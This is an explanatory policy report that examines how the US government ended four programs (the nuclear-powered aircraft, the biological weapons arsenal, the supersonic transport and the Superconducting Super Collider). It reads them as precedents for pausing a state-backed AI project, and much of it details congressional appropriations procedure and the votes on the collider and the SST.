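# How governments halt advanced technology programs: four US cases and what they imply for pausing a state-backed AI project

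## What counts as a halt, and who can order one

Between 1961 and 1993, the United States government stopped four large, active technology programs: a nuclear-powered aircraft, an arsenal of biological weapons, a supersonic airliner and a giant particle accelerator. All four had run for years and had powerful defenders. They are rough precedents for a government, or several together, trying to stop a state-backed AI project (a program to build frontier AI that one or more governments fund, own or direct) that is already funded and staffed. How good the precedents are depends on what exactly stopped, who stopped it and why.

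### The four programs

The nuclear-powered aircraft was to be a military plane whose jet engines drew their heat from an onboard reactor. The Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that then ran the country's nuclear work, pursued it together from 1946 until March 1961. The *Review of the Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program*, published in 1963 by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), puts the cost at about $1,040 million, with the Air Force and the AEC paying almost equal shares. Contractors had run turbojets on nuclear heat on the ground, but nobody had built a prototype of the airplane.

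The offensive biological weapons program developed and stockpiled disease agents for the armed forces. President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and extended the ban to toxins in February 1970. *Biological warfare*, a book review in Issues in Science and Technology, says that the program had just come to fruition after 25 years of work, and that the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

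The supersonic transport (SST) was a passenger jet that Boeing was designing for the airlines, with engines from General Electric and most of the funding from the federal government. Congress cut off that funding in March 1971. *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of the book *Advice and Dissent*, puts the spending since 1963 at nearly a billion dollars. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade group, gave a similar total that included money from the companies and the airlines, so the taxpayers' share may have been smaller.

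In October 1993, Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator that the Department of Energy was building in Texas for research physicists. The American Institute of Physics's *Looking Back* (1993) reported that month that the project had cost more than $2 billion, including a contribution from Texas. The construction estimate had risen from around $4 billion to something under $11 billion.

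### Halt, termination and pause

A halt is a government decision that stops work on a program already under way. It is a termination if the government intends it to be permanent, and a pause if the government states a condition or a date for resuming.

Many unwelcome budget decisions fall short of a halt. In his 28 March 1961 message to Congress on the defense budget, President Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft program but only cut back the B-70, a bomber that would fly at three times the speed of sound. He dropped the plan to develop it as a full weapon system, though he asked for $220 million to continue with a small number of prototypes and keep the option open. Engineers stayed at work, and the reduced project was still to cost a total of $1.3 billion by 1967.

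All four cases were terminations, but a termination seldom ends all the related work. Kennedy moved research on high-temperature materials and reactors to the AEC's budget and kept some of the scientific teams at their existing plants. Nixon let research on defenses against biological attack continue. Both programs ended, but much of the knowledge stayed where it was. Destroying the biological stockpile went further and made Nixon's decision harder to reverse.

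None of the four halts included terms for restarting, so they bear on pauses only indirectly. A pause, unlike a termination, requires someone to pay to keep facilities and staff ready. GAO found a small example in the nuclear aircraft program, where the AEC had extended a contract for processing high-purity yttrium oxide for months just to preserve production capability. The contractor was willing to negotiate a standby arrangement that would have served the same purpose, and GAO judged the extra spending unnecessary.

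### How Congress stops a program

Under the Constitution, money leaves the Treasury only through an appropriation, the act by which Congress funds a program, normally for one year at a time. Congress can therefore end a program without forbidding it, by declining to fund it for the next year. It can do this even if a separate law authorizes the program. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the current steps.

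The president sends Congress a budget request, due by the first Monday in February, and each agency follows with a detailed justification. The House and Senate Appropriations Committees now have twelve subcommittees each, and each subcommittee handles one bill. It usually holds hearings, drafts the bill, votes on amendments and sends the result to the full committee, which can amend it again. A program can lose its funding at this stage, before most members of Congress have voted on it. On the floor of either chamber, members can move to strike an item or restore one. Because both chambers must pass an identical text, they settle their differences either in a conference, a negotiating committee whose members come from the Appropriations Committees, or by passing amendments back and forth. Each chamber votes on the outcome, and the president signs or vetoes the bill.

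Whether a program is halted can depend on which side needs a majority, and that depends on what the text being voted on already contains. On 24 March 1971 the Senate voted on whether to restore money for the SST prototypes, so the airplane's supporters needed the majority. Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 23* records that they lost, with 46 votes for and 51 against. In 1993 the collider's opponents in the House needed the majority, because the conferees had restored its funding in full and the opponents had to vote that version down.

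If Congress refuses to fund a program, a president who wants it can do little, because vetoing a bill does not appropriate money. One chamber can also deny the money on its own if it holds out long enough, but this delays the many other things funded by the same bill.

But deadlock tends to favor a program that is already running. When Congress has not passed appropriations by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that in recent practice extends funding at about the previous year's rate and, in most cases, bars agencies from starting new activities. If Congress does not pass the stopgap either, there is a funding gap, and the affected agencies must stop most operations. A funding gap is not a halt in the sense used for the four cases, because nobody has decided against any particular program.

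Some of the procedure has become stricter since 1993. According to Saturno and Lynch, since 2017 the House has considered these bills only under rules that restrict floor amendments to those the Rules Committee has approved in advance. A member who wants to offer an amendment striking a program from the bill now needs that committee's permission. In the Senate, ending debate on a contested bill takes 60 votes.

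### How a president stops a program

A president can order a program to end, or can leave it out of the budget request and look to Congress to agree. Nixon could end the biological weapons program by order, without a vote, because the weapons belonged to the armed forces he commanded. Kennedy used a more careful phrase in 1961, "we propose to terminate", because Congress controlled the money for the coming year. Congress can always put an omitted program back in the bill, but the program's defenders must then find majorities in both chambers for something the administration says it does not want.

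Both men acted before the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed because presidents had at times refused to spend money it had granted. GAO's summary of the law, *Impoundment Control Act*, describes two forms of withholding that correspond roughly to a pause and a termination. A deferral delays spending, but not past the end of the fiscal year. The law allows it only to provide for contingencies, to capture savings from changed requirements or greater efficiency, or where another statute specifically permits it. A rescission cancels the money permanently. The president may propose one for policy reasons, but can withhold the funds for only 45 days of continuous congressional session. If Congress has not passed a rescission bill by then, the agency must make the money available.

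Presidents have rarely succeeded with this procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025) describes the Rescissions Act of July 2025 as its first successful use since 1992. Congress is much readier to cancel funds itself and regularly considers doing so, most often in ordinary appropriations bills (Saturno, *The Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, 2025). A president might also try proposing a rescission so late that the funds expire while Congress is still considering it. GAO holds that the Impoundment Control Act does not permit this, but that reading is still disputed.

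A president can therefore lawfully pause a funded program only on narrow grounds, which do not include mere disagreement over policy. Some delays are still lawful. When GAO examined the Interior Department's pause of a large water-recycling program in July 2025, it found no violation.

Presidents ended the nuclear aircraft and biological weapons programs, and Congress ended the SST and the collider. Only the collider was canceled after the 1974 law, so neither presidential case shows how a president's attempt to halt a program would fare under that law.

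### Three possible drivers, and a test for each

Accounts of why a program ended usually give several reasons, and the people who ended it had an interest in giving respectable ones. It helps to look for a driver, meaning a factor without which the halt would probably not have happened when it did. The definition includes timing because some of these programs might well have ended later for other reasons. A halt can have more than one driver, and the three candidates are budget, evidence and leadership.

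The budget test is whether the program would have survived had money been easy. That can't be observed directly, so the practical check is to look at what else the same government was willing to fund. Aviation Week (1961) reported that the defense message that cancelled the nuclear aircraft also raised the defense request by $1.954 billion, which weighs against a simple shortage of money. Kennedy may still have judged the aircraft poor value, and he did expect to avoid spending at least another $1 billion to reach a first experimental flight. In 1993 the pressure to cut spending was real, yet the space station kept its funding despite having many of the collider's problems. AIP attributed the difference to the station supporting more jobs in more places. The station thus had the stronger constituency, meaning the agencies, firms, districts and professions that gain from a program and defend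 it. A tight budget can explain why Congress wanted to cut something without explaining why it chose the collider.

The test for evidence is whether a finding about feasibility, usefulness or harm changed the decision-makers' minds. A weapon's usefulness often depends on whether there is a military requirement for it, meaning a formal statement by the armed forces that they need it for a defined task, and on whether a substitute already does the job well enough. During the nuclear aircraft program, the AEC voiced concern that it might perfect a reactor for which no requirement existed. Kennedy thought missiles were an adequate substitute for the B-70.

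The availability of a finding is not enough to meet the test. When Kennedy launched the SST in 1963, he named three dangers that could justify redirecting or ending it: unsolved technical problems, poor economics and a sonic boom the public would not tolerate. *The Supersonic Transport* argues that all three had come to pass by 1969. Nixon had two unfavorable reviews that year, one of which recommended termination, but he continued the program. By this test, evidence was not driving the president's decision in 1969. Whether the same findings influenced Congress two years later is a separate question.

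The leadership test is whether a particular person stopped a program that others with the same facts had let continue. It works best when the officeholder changes and little else does. The outgoing Eisenhower administration's budget of January 1961 halved the work on the nuclear aircraft by funding only one of its two engine designs, without settling which. About ten weeks later, Kennedy ended both. Reactor technology can hardly have changed in that time. But a new president also brings new advisers and has no past decisions to defend, and the test cannot easily separate those advantages from the president's personal qualities.

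It is even harder to apply to Congress, where hundreds of people decide. By AIP's count, 81 of the 113 first-term members who took part in the key 1993 House vote opposed the collider. Turnover on that scale can have much the same effect as a new leader, but it shouldn't be credited to any one person.

### The question of rivals

Each of the four programs had at least an alleged foreign competitor, so the cases can't be set aside on the grounds that the United States could stop only because it had no rival. This matters because precedents set without a rival would be worth little to a government that believed another state was close behind it in AI.

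A foreign rival is another state with a competing program that decision-makers believe would gain if they stopped their own. The definition depends on belief because officials act on what they think the other side is doing, and they may be wrong. "There was no rival" can therefore mean that no competing program existed, or that one existed but officials had stopped fearing it. Only a case in which officials feared a competing program and stopped their own anyway would show a government halting under competition.

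Belief in a foreign rival can change greatly within a single program, as it did with the SST. Fear that the Soviets or the British and French would dominate the market helped start the program. By 1969 one of Nixon's review panels had concluded that the threat was not materializing, though Nixon still gave American leadership in air transport as his main reason for continuing. The nuclear aircraft and the biological weapons were Cold War arms programs, and the Soviet Union was the obvious candidate for a rival. European physicists were planning a large accelerator of their own while the collider was under construction, but the collider's critics in Congress complained mainly that foreign governments were contributing too little to the American machine.

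## How Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider would have sent two beams of protons around a 54-mile underground ring south of Dallas and made them collide at an energy of 40 trillion electron volts. Physicists hoped above all to find the Higgs boson, or whatever else gives elementary particles their mass. According to Riordan's *A bridge too far* (2016), the Reagan administration launched the project to win back American leadership in a field where Europe had been gaining ground. The House of Representatives voted 331 to 92 in 1989 to go ahead with construction, but in 1993 it voted 282 to 143 to stop.

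### From $4 billion to $11 billion

GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) traces the collider's estimated cost from $4 billion in 1984 to $5.1 billion in 1989 and $8.2 billion in 1990. GAO cautioned that some of these estimates left out costs that others included, or covered different periods. The Department of Energy had also given Congress an estimate of $5.3 billion in 1987, which allowed for inflation and assumed completion in 1996. Some of the early growth may therefore reflect differences in how the estimates were calculated.

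By 1989 the department was treating $5.9 billion as a ceiling. AIP quotes a top official who said the government would build the collider for that sum or not at all. Late that year it became clear that the design might miss its intended collision rate, and that reducing the risk would cost roughly $2 billion more. The designers widened the magnets' aperture, the opening the beam passes through, which made the magnets larger and more complex. They also doubled the energy of the injector, the chain of smaller accelerators that feeds protons into the main ring. Dylla (2016), reviewing the book *Tunnel Visions* by Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, notes that these changes would have sped up commissioning and increased confidence that the machine would reach full energy.

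Wolfgang Panofsky, the founding director of Stanford's accelerator laboratory, argued for lowering the collider's energy from 40 to 35 TeV, which would have saved hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly everyone else in the field disagreed, and in 1990 an advisory panel unanimously backed staying at 40 TeV. Riordan thinks the choice was partly political, since a weaker machine would have led people to ask why Americans didn't join the one Europe was planning. In January 1991 the department set a new official estimate, or baseline, of $8.25 billion, with completion in 1999.

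The last rise, to $11 billion, came from counting omitted costs, not from changes to the design. In *Superconducting Super Collider's Total Estimated Cost Will Exceed $11 Billion*, Rezendes (1993), GAO's director for energy and science issues, told a House subcommittee that the baseline had left out $1.2 billion that the Department of Energy expected other budgets and payers to cover. The largest omissions were $543 million for the detectors that would record the collisions and $400 million for running the injector before the collider opened. The department replied, correctly, that it had always estimated accelerator costs this way, but GAO had been objecting to the practice since 1986.

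The rest of the cost increase came from delay caused by an attempt to spend less each year. In April 1993 President Clinton requested $640 million for the coming year, but planned to cut funding to $551 million the year after and keep it below $600 million through fiscal 1997. Construction would take three years longer, with more overheads and higher prices from inflation. The department estimated the extra cost at about $2 billion, plus or minus 20 percent. GAO used the low end of that range, $1.6 billion, to reach a total of just over $11 billion. The collider's laboratory calculated that it could never finish the machine if federal funding were capped even lower, at $550 million a year, because overheads and inflation would consume most of the money after 2000. Department officials said managers could rearrange the work to fit a smaller budget, but only up to a point.

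The $2.8 billion difference between the official baseline and GAO's total came from delay and from items the baseline omitted. Any overspending by the builders would add to that. About two weeks before the hearing, the contractor had given GAO documents listing another $2 billion in possible increases, about $600 million of which officials considered realistic. With more than 80 percent of the project still to build, GAO did not think anyone could reliably estimate the final cost.

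### The audits

The contractor was the Universities Research Association (URA), a nonprofit group of 79 research universities. It could recruit the physicists, but it had none of the corporate systems that a project of this size needs. Its contract required a cost and schedule control system, which compares the work done with the money spent so that managers can see early when a task is going over budget. URA gave the system low priority and produced the first monthly report from it in December 1992, nearly four years after winning the contract in January 1989.

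GAO's February 1993 audit, *Super Collider Is Over Budget and Behind Schedule*, shows some of what managers had been missing. URA's accounts recorded a net saving of $2.1 million as of October 1992, but they would have shown a deficit of $19.9 million if URA had promptly entered the cost increases it already knew about. The main construction subcontractor was 19 percent behind schedule and 51 percent over its baseline cost, and on that trend it would finish about $630 million over a baseline of $1.25 billion. Magnet development contracts were heading for overruns of 25 and 37 percent. To hold the total down, the department was considering postponing one of the two large detectors, which would have made the collider less useful.

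The department objected that trends are unreliable so early in a project and said it was already changing contracts to control costs. This is a reasonable answer to the $630 million projection, but it doesn't explain why the contractor had left known cost increases out of its accounts.

Small questionable expenses also hurt the collider. AIP quotes Senator Malcolm Wallop, a supporter, who thought the expenses might be minor but said that "small amounts of money spent on scandalous things" were about all that members of Congress could understand of the program. In late June 1993, Representative John Dingell, who chaired a hearing on the collider's management, called the project one of the worst cases of contract mismanagement his panel had seen.

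### The missing foreign money

The project's baseline included $1.7 billion in foreign contributions, mostly from governments. By December 1992, about $15 million had arrived. In January 1993, the energy secretary told Congress that he was confident of only $400 million by 1999, and that the full sum was very unlikely without a large contribution from Japan. Unless American taxpayers covered the other $1.3 billion, the schedule would slip again, and each year of delay would add about $400 million to the cost.

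The United States had trouble persuading other countries to join the project because it was meant to overtake them and restore American leadership. In the American Physical Society's newspaper, Raddick reported on a later panel discussion among people who had been involved. Herwig Schopper, a former head of the European laboratory CERN, told the panel that Europe had already committed itself to its own machines. Europeans and Japanese also could not tell whether the collider was an American project or an international one. In 1992, advisers to President George H. W. Bush suggested that he ask Japan's leaders about taking part, but he didn't.

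Clinton did not ask Japan for money either. Early in 1993 his energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, circulated a draft letter from him asking the Japanese prime minister for a billion dollars. The president's science adviser and two other aides recommended against sending it. The two aides also passed on a strong objection from the National Security Council that Japan might conclude Washington cared more about the collider than about Japanese aid to Russia. The White House never sent the letter. Riordan, who learned of these memos when they surfaced in 2014, thinks a Japanese contribution might have saved the project. We can't know that, but a billion dollars would have closed most of the gap and removed one of the critics' favorite arguments.

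### The votes

The House first voted to end the collider's funding in June 1992. The Senate still supported the project, and the conference committee restored the money. AIP's *House Passes SSC Funding Bill; SSC Opponents Outraged* (1992) reports that on 17 September the House defeated a motion to return the bill to conference and passed it by 245 votes to 143, with $517 million for the collider.

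The opponents, led by Jim Slattery, a Kansas Democrat, and Sherwood Boehlert, a New York Republican, spent the following year trying to prevent a repeat. On 24 June 1993 the House voted 280 to 141 for Slattery's amendment to end the project, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > House > Vote 262* (1993), although some AIP bulletins put the losing side at 150. In August Slattery, Boehlert and 115 colleagues wrote to the speaker, Thomas Foley, asking him to appoint opponents of the collider to the next conference. AIP's *Battle Over SSC in House Heating Up* (1993) reported on 7 October that Foley was about to refuse.

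The Senate, meanwhile, had continued to support the collider. On 30 September it voted 57 to 42 to table an amendment to terminate the project, which killed the amendment without a direct vote on its substance, according to Voteview's *103rd Congress > Senate > Vote 296* (1993). The bill then went to a conference made up mostly of collider supporters from the two Appropriations Committees, according to American Banker's *Again, House says no to Super Collider funds; bill returns to conferees*. They approved the full $640 million that Clinton had requested, more than the $620 million in the House committee's own bill before Slattery's amendment.

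On 19 October the conference bill came back to the House. AIP's *Back to the Precipice* (1993) reports that John Myers of Indiana, a senior Republican appropriator who supported the collider, tried to avoid a direct vote on it. He moved to send the bill back without specific instructions, and asked the House to cut off debate so that nobody could amend his motion. The House refused to cut off debate by 264 votes to 159 (Voteview, *Key Vote 103rd Congress > House > Vote 494*, 1993). That let Slattery offer his own version, which sent the bill back with instructions to terminate the collider. It passed by 282 to 143 (Voteview, *103rd Congress > House > Vote 495*, 1993).

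The Senate could still have held out, but the department's stopgap funding had about a day left, and the same bill funded water projects, nuclear weapons work and the department's other research. J. Bennett Johnston of Louisiana, the collider's chief defender in the Senate, said that the House was wrong but had "a right to be wrong". The conferees met on 21 October, this time with Slattery and Boehlert present, and took two hours to agree to terminate the project.

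### Why shutting out the critics backfired

Keeping opponents out of the conference had worked in 1992, but in 1993 it gave them a second argument. Boehlert told the House that the question was whether members would stick to their position or "be sabotaged by a small group of appropriations conferees". Resentment of the Appropriations Committees was already growing, and a member could share it without having any view on particle accelerators. Full funding also left members who might have accepted a reduced collider with no compromise to vote for.

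This anger seems to have added few votes, if any, since opponents had 280 in June, before the conference met, and 282 in October. It more likely kept members from dropping their opposition, as some had in September 1992.

Both returning and first-term House members opposed the collider, though another popular explanation for its defeat focuses on the first-term members. Many of them had campaigned on cutting spending and knew little about the project, and they opposed it by 81 to 32 in the October vote. Returning members opposed it by 201 to 111, so supporters would have needed 102 of the 113 newcomers to win. The House had also voted to end the project in June 1992, before any of the newcomers arrived. The newcomers made the defeat bigger, and their mood may have influenced other members.

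### How hard Clinton pressed

Clinton supported the collider in public and asked for more money than it had received the year before, but people disagreed at the time about how hard he worked for it. AIP collected descriptions ranging from a "medium" push to the claim by Senator Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, that he hadn't tried to help. Hutchison was a vocal critic of his economic plan and had little reason to be generous. Still, the unsent letter to Japan is more consistent with her account than with his public statements, and the White House was also busy that autumn with health care and the North American trade agreement.

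Most House Democrats voted to end the project, but AIP's *House Vote on Termination of the SSC* (1993) lists 85 Democrats among the collider's 143 supporters. The majority leader, Richard Gephardt, defended it as a source of ideas, technology and jobs. AIP observed afterwards that nobody was treating the result as a defeat for the new administration, which suggests that President Clinton had risked little political capital on the collider.

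Saving the collider would have required 70 of its 282 opponents, or one in four, to change sides, which would have been hard for any president to achieve. Clinton signed the bill. Deseret News' *Clinton reluctantly kills super collider project* (1993) reports that he chided Congress for adding water projects he had not requested while it ended the collider.

### The deficit or the managers

*The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) emphasizes the end of the Cold War, which Riordan argues affected both the perceived need to reduce deficits and the priorities of American science. Opponents in Congress cited cost. In *Selections from House Debate on Superconducting Super Collider Funding* (AIP, 1993), Representative Slattery ties the vote to a $300 billion deficit. The same Congress ended an advanced rocket motor program and the subsidies for honey and wool. Representative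 Boehlert said the collider was good science but not affordable science, and few of his allies claimed otherwise. The physicists who opposed it mostly feared for the budgets of other fields.

Riordan later put more weight on the project itself. In the 2015 book with Hoddeson and Kolb and in his 2016 article, he argues that the collider was too much for the American high-energy physics community to manage. The government chose an empty site in Texas instead of extending Fermilab, the accelerator laboratory near Chicago, so URA had to assemble an organization from scratch. Many senior physicists would not move. The laboratory hired engineers from the shrinking defense industry, and they clashed with the physicists over how to run things. The book describes four levels of management, two at URA and two in the department, which communicated poorly. Thomas Kirk, who had worked on the design and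 later on the closeout, said at the panel Raddick covered that the magnet team's manager had no experience with magnets. Riordan writes that the project had no effective manager until 1992.

These explanations are hard to separate by timing, because the Cold War ended and the price jumped in the same few years. Comparing the collider with other projects helps more. Kirk pointed out that other large physics projects had doubled in cost during design and still got the money to finish, so an overrun alone did not necessarily end a project.

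Of the rise in the collider's estimated cost to $11 billion, about $2 billion came from a deliberate change of design, $1.2 billion from items the department had left out, and at least $1.6 billion from the administration's decision to spend more slowly. This suggests that poor management was not the main cause, since most of the rise would then have come from overruns. The deficit led Congress to look for cuts and, by slowing the schedule, also raised the price that critics quoted. The managers were slow to disclose cost increases, which made each one look like a loss of control.

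Riordan thinks a new project manager and a working control system had improved matters by 1993, too late to repair the collider's reputation. But GAO found that June that the system was running on inaccurate data. In either case, the House had already voted once to stop the project, eight months before the critical February audit. Riordan believes that a smaller collider of 20 TeV, or an extension of Fermilab, probably would have survived the same Congress. Even if one had survived, it would have been both cheaper and easier to manage, so we could not tell whether cost or management mattered more.

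The budget was a driver of the cancellation, because the collider would probably have survived if money had not been tight. The House had backed it heavily in 1989, the Senate never stopped supporting it, and its leading opponents objected to its price rather than its purpose. But all the savings would come in later years. The final bill provided $640 million to shut the collider down, the same amount the conferees had wanted to spend on building it.

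What members of Congress learned about the collider's price between 1989 and 1992 probably changed minds, given how far the vote moved. The audits of 1993 then made it harder for them to return to supporting the project. No finding about the physics changed anyone's mind.

Leadership is a weak explanation for the cancellation. President Clinton, the House majority leader, most of the Senate and the appropriators all supported the collider and lost. Bush, who claimed Texas as his home state, supported it more strongly than Clinton, and it survived his last year in office, but the House had voted to end it under him too.

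### What was left

The Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives* reported that the project was about one-fifth complete when work stopped, and that crews had built 11 of the 54 miles of tunnel near Waxahachie. The shutdown money equaled nearly a third of the about $2 billion already spent. AIP's *Congressional Language Terminating the SSC* (1993) sets out the terms, which allowed up to 90 days' termination pay for full-time employees of the contractors and designated subcontractors. Clinton said he was glad that the bill would help the workers and communities affected, and ordered O'Leary to report on what American high-energy physics could do without its planned centerpiece.

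Eighteen months earlier, when Congress had provided about $1.3 billion, GAO had predicted in its testimony *Federal Research* (1992) that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose and other countries did not pay. Both problems occurred, and Congress cancelled the project anyway. Leadership in high-energy physics passed to Europe, where physicists at CERN later found the Higgs boson. Dylla, writing in 2016, thought the field had still not fully recovered in the United States.

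## How Congress ended the supersonic transport against the president's wishes

The Senate turned against the supersonic transport in less than a year, whereas the House took about three years to turn against the collider. On 17 December 1969 William Proxmire, a Wisconsin Democrat, moved to strike the airplane's funding from the transportation bill, and Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 224* shows that he lost by 22 votes to 58. He tried again on 3 December 1970 and won by 52 to 41, a result that Time called surprising.

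The Senate voted on the SST twice more the following spring. A "yes" helped the plane in one of the four votes and hurt it in the other three, so the table sorts votes by whether they helped or hurt the plane.

| Date | Question before the Senate | Votes for the SST | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 1969 | Remove the SST's funds | 58 | 22 |
| 3 December 1970 | Remove $289.9 million | 41 | 52 |
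| 24 March 1971 | Restore money for the prototypes | 46 | 51 |
| 19 May 1971 | Remove $85.3 million meant to revive the program | 37 | 58 |

Richard Nixon was president throughout and supported the airplane each time. Nearly the same senators cast the first two votes, because most of those elected in November 1970 did not take their seats until January. Twenty senators had not voted in 1969. Even if all of them had sided with Proxmire a year later, he would have needed about ten former opponents to reach 52 votes. Something in 1970 must have changed those opponents' minds, although much of the case against the airplane was already years old.

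### Why the government was paying for an airliner

American manufacturers dominated the world market for long-distance airliners in the early 1960s, and the government did not run their civilian projects. Bell's *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (1974), a history thesis, describes the supersonic transport (SST) as the first civilian aviation program that the federal government sponsored and directed.

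Fear of foreign competition peaked in June 1963, when Pan American World Airways took options on six Concordes, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France were developing together. The next day, Kennedy announced an American program, which a committee under Vice President Lyndon Johnson had just recommended. The program's backers in the aircraft industry, the aviation agencies and the Air Force feared for American prestige, exports and one of the country's strongest industries. Kennedy spoke at the Air Force Academy, and his announcement there also reassured officers disappointed over the B-70 bomber that work on large supersonic aircraft would continue.

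The commercial case was weak from the start. Kennedy's proposal used market estimates from the Stanford Research Institute, which had concluded that there was "no economic justification for an SST program". The manufacturers bidding for the contract could make only a marginal case that the airplane would compete with large ordinary jets. The government nevertheless paid most of the cost of a product that private investors had little reason to finance.

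Kennedy asked for a 350,000-pound airplane that could carry a tenth of its weight 4,000 miles. It was to cruise at more than 2.2 times the speed of sound, use existing airports and cost about as much to operate as an ordinary jet. At that speed, air friction would overheat aluminum, so the builders had to use titanium, which was more expensive and harder to work.

Boeing won the design competition in 1966 with a "swing wing" that would spread out for takeoff and landing and fold back for fast flight. The program then moved on to building two prototypes. Boeing's contract required them to be very close to the airplane that airlines would eventually buy and to perform outstandingly at takeoff and landing, so flying them would have tested the design itself as well as the idea of supersonic travel.

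In 1968 Boeing gave up on the swing wing because the machinery that held and moved it was too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the program, could accept a less economical airplane of the planned size, choose a larger one with a stronger sonic boom, or cancel. It chose the larger one. An unnamed official had already told the New York Times in 1966, "We are all-out for economics now and to hell with the boom." The design weight reached 750,000 pounds, as much as a Boeing 747.

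### Boom, noise and money

An airplane flying faster than sound produces a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a loud bang. This sonic boom follows the airplane for as long as it stays supersonic, across a strip of land tens of miles wide. Engineers measure the boom by how much it briefly raises the air pressure, in pounds per square foot. Kennedy's limits were 1.5 pounds in cruise and 2 pounds during acceleration. According to his proposal, a boom of 1.5 pounds would draw scattered complaints, and one of 2.5 pounds would be comparable to an explosion or thunder at close range. The enlarged Boeing design would have produced about 2 pounds in cruise and 3.5 pounds during acceleration.

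The FAA had good evidence of how people would react to sonic booms. In 1964 it exposed the 300,000 residents of Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. More than 15,000 people complained, and almost 5,000 filed claims for broken glass and plaster. At the end, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than a quarter did not, and the booms were much weaker than those of the airplane Boeing later designed. The FAA still based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land.

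Airport noise got less attention until late in the program, although NASA had warned in 1960 that designers should consider it early. The FAA did not set up its engine competition to compare noise levels directly. It rejected a relatively quiet Pratt & Whitney engine in favor of a General Electric one that would have been far louder to the side of the runway than any jet then flying.

The physicist Richard Garwin, who had advised the White House on the SST, gave Congress the most quoted comparison when he testified in 1970 that one SST would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He was comparing the SST's 125 decibels with the 108 allowed for large subsonic jets. Ten extra decibels mean ten times the sound energy, so a gap of 17 means about 50 times the energy. The Department of Transportation disputed the comparison, but the technical witnesses at a Senate hearing agreed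 with Garwin. His arithmetic was right, but listeners could easily overestimate how loud the SST would seem. People usually hear ten extra decibels as roughly twice as loud, so the SST would have sounded a little over three times as loud as one jumbo jet.

Laurence Moss, an engineer who had worked on the program as a White House fellow, calculated that people 15 miles from an SST would suffer about the same disturbance as people one mile from an ordinary jet. In October 1970 the Federation of American Scientists, a lobbying group, sent every senator maps of the affected areas, which covered all or most of metropolitan New York, Boston, Los Angeles, San Francisco and Seattle, where Boeing was based.

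The boom also made the airplane a worse investment. When Nixon decided in September 1969 to continue the program, his one concession to critics was a promise that the SST would not fly supersonically over the United States. The promise removed much of the nuisance but also took away routes where the airplane could have used its speed. Another study called *The Supersonic Transport*, written by George Chatham and Franklin Huddle for the Library of Congress, acknowledged that confining supersonic flight to the oceans would reduce the airplane's economic advantage. The administration did not sound fully committed to the promise. In August 1970 Nixon told a group of schoolchildren on television that by 1980 they would fly from Washington to Los Angeles in an hour and a half.

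Fuel use was another commercial weakness. Moss estimated that the SST would burn about 0.33 pounds of fuel per seat per mile, twice as much as a 747. He calculated that 500 SSTs, each making three transatlantic round trips a day, would burn almost as much fuel as all 105 million motor vehicles in the United States. Airlines might never have bought that many, but with fewer sales the program would have been even less likely to justify its cost.

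### What was known about ozone

Concern about the upper atmosphere came last. One of Nixon's review panels mentioned in 1969 that water vapor from the exhaust might affect the weather, but most people outside the government still treated such warnings as scare stories.

In May 1970 Russell Train, chairman of Nixon's own Council on Environmental Quality, made concerns about the supersonic transport's effect on the atmosphere respectable. He told Proxmire's Joint Economic Committee that SSTs would fly in the stratosphere, at 60,000 to 70,000 feet. Air at that height mixes very little with the air above and below it, so exhaust can stay there for years. Train estimated that a fleet of 500 American SSTs and Concordes could in time raise the amount of water there by 50 to 100 percent. The extra water might warm the earth's surface or form clouds that blocked sunlight. It might also destroy some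 of the ozone, which shields the ground from dangerous ultraviolet radiation. A group of scientists who met that summer to study global environmental problems largely agreed with him and expressed "genuine concern".

When the Senate voted on 24 March 1971, it had heard from credible people that a large fleet might thin the ozone layer, mainly through water vapor, but nobody had shown that it would. People were also discussing a possible link between thinner ozone and skin cancer, and Chatham and Huddle gave it a section in the edition of their study that went to a House science subcommittee that April. They described the exhaust's effects on climate as conjectural.

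Train was probably right to single out ozone but wrong about the main chemical. He had listed nitrogen oxides among the exhaust gases but blamed water for the loss of ozone. In the summer of 1971, after the program had ended, the Berkeley chemist Harold Johnston argued in *Science* that nitrogen oxides from SSTs could seriously damage the ozone layer. A few years later, *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter in *Advice and Dissent*, said that nitrogen oxides might be a much greater danger than people had thought in 1969, and water vapor perhaps a smaller one. It predicted that the question would stay unsettled until scientists had better models of how air moves in the stratosphere. Johnston's argument later became the best-known scientific objection to the airplane, but it came too late to influence any of the four Senate votes.

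### How expert advice reached Congress

The administration tried to keep both of Nixon's 1969 reviews confidential. A committee of officials from several departments conducted one of them, with panels on the economics, the environment, the balance of payments and the aerospace industry. The environment panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable. The economics panel saw "a large element of doubt" about whether the SST could compete. In the other review, technical experts from outside the government, led by Garwin, recommended ending the program.

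Representative Henry Reuss, another Wisconsin Democrat, forced the release of the committee's papers in time for the votes of late 1969. Garwin's report, in which the president's own experts assessed the program as a whole and advised him to stop it, stayed secret until long after the debate ended. Congress therefore had unfavorable findings on each part of the program, but not the experts' overall assessment.

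Garwin's report was secret, but Lee DuBridge, the president's science adviser, mentioned it in public, and congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify. He described how the FAA had relaxed Boeing's contract each time the company failed to meet it, until it was doubtful whether the airplane would fit on existing airfields. He also wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited individual members of Congress who supported the program. An official of the New England Sierra Club thought that a 90-minute conversation with Garwin did more than anything else to turn Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire against the SST. The club was campaigning against the airplane and had reason to emphasize Garwin's influence, but few accounts of the affair connect advice so directly to a vote.

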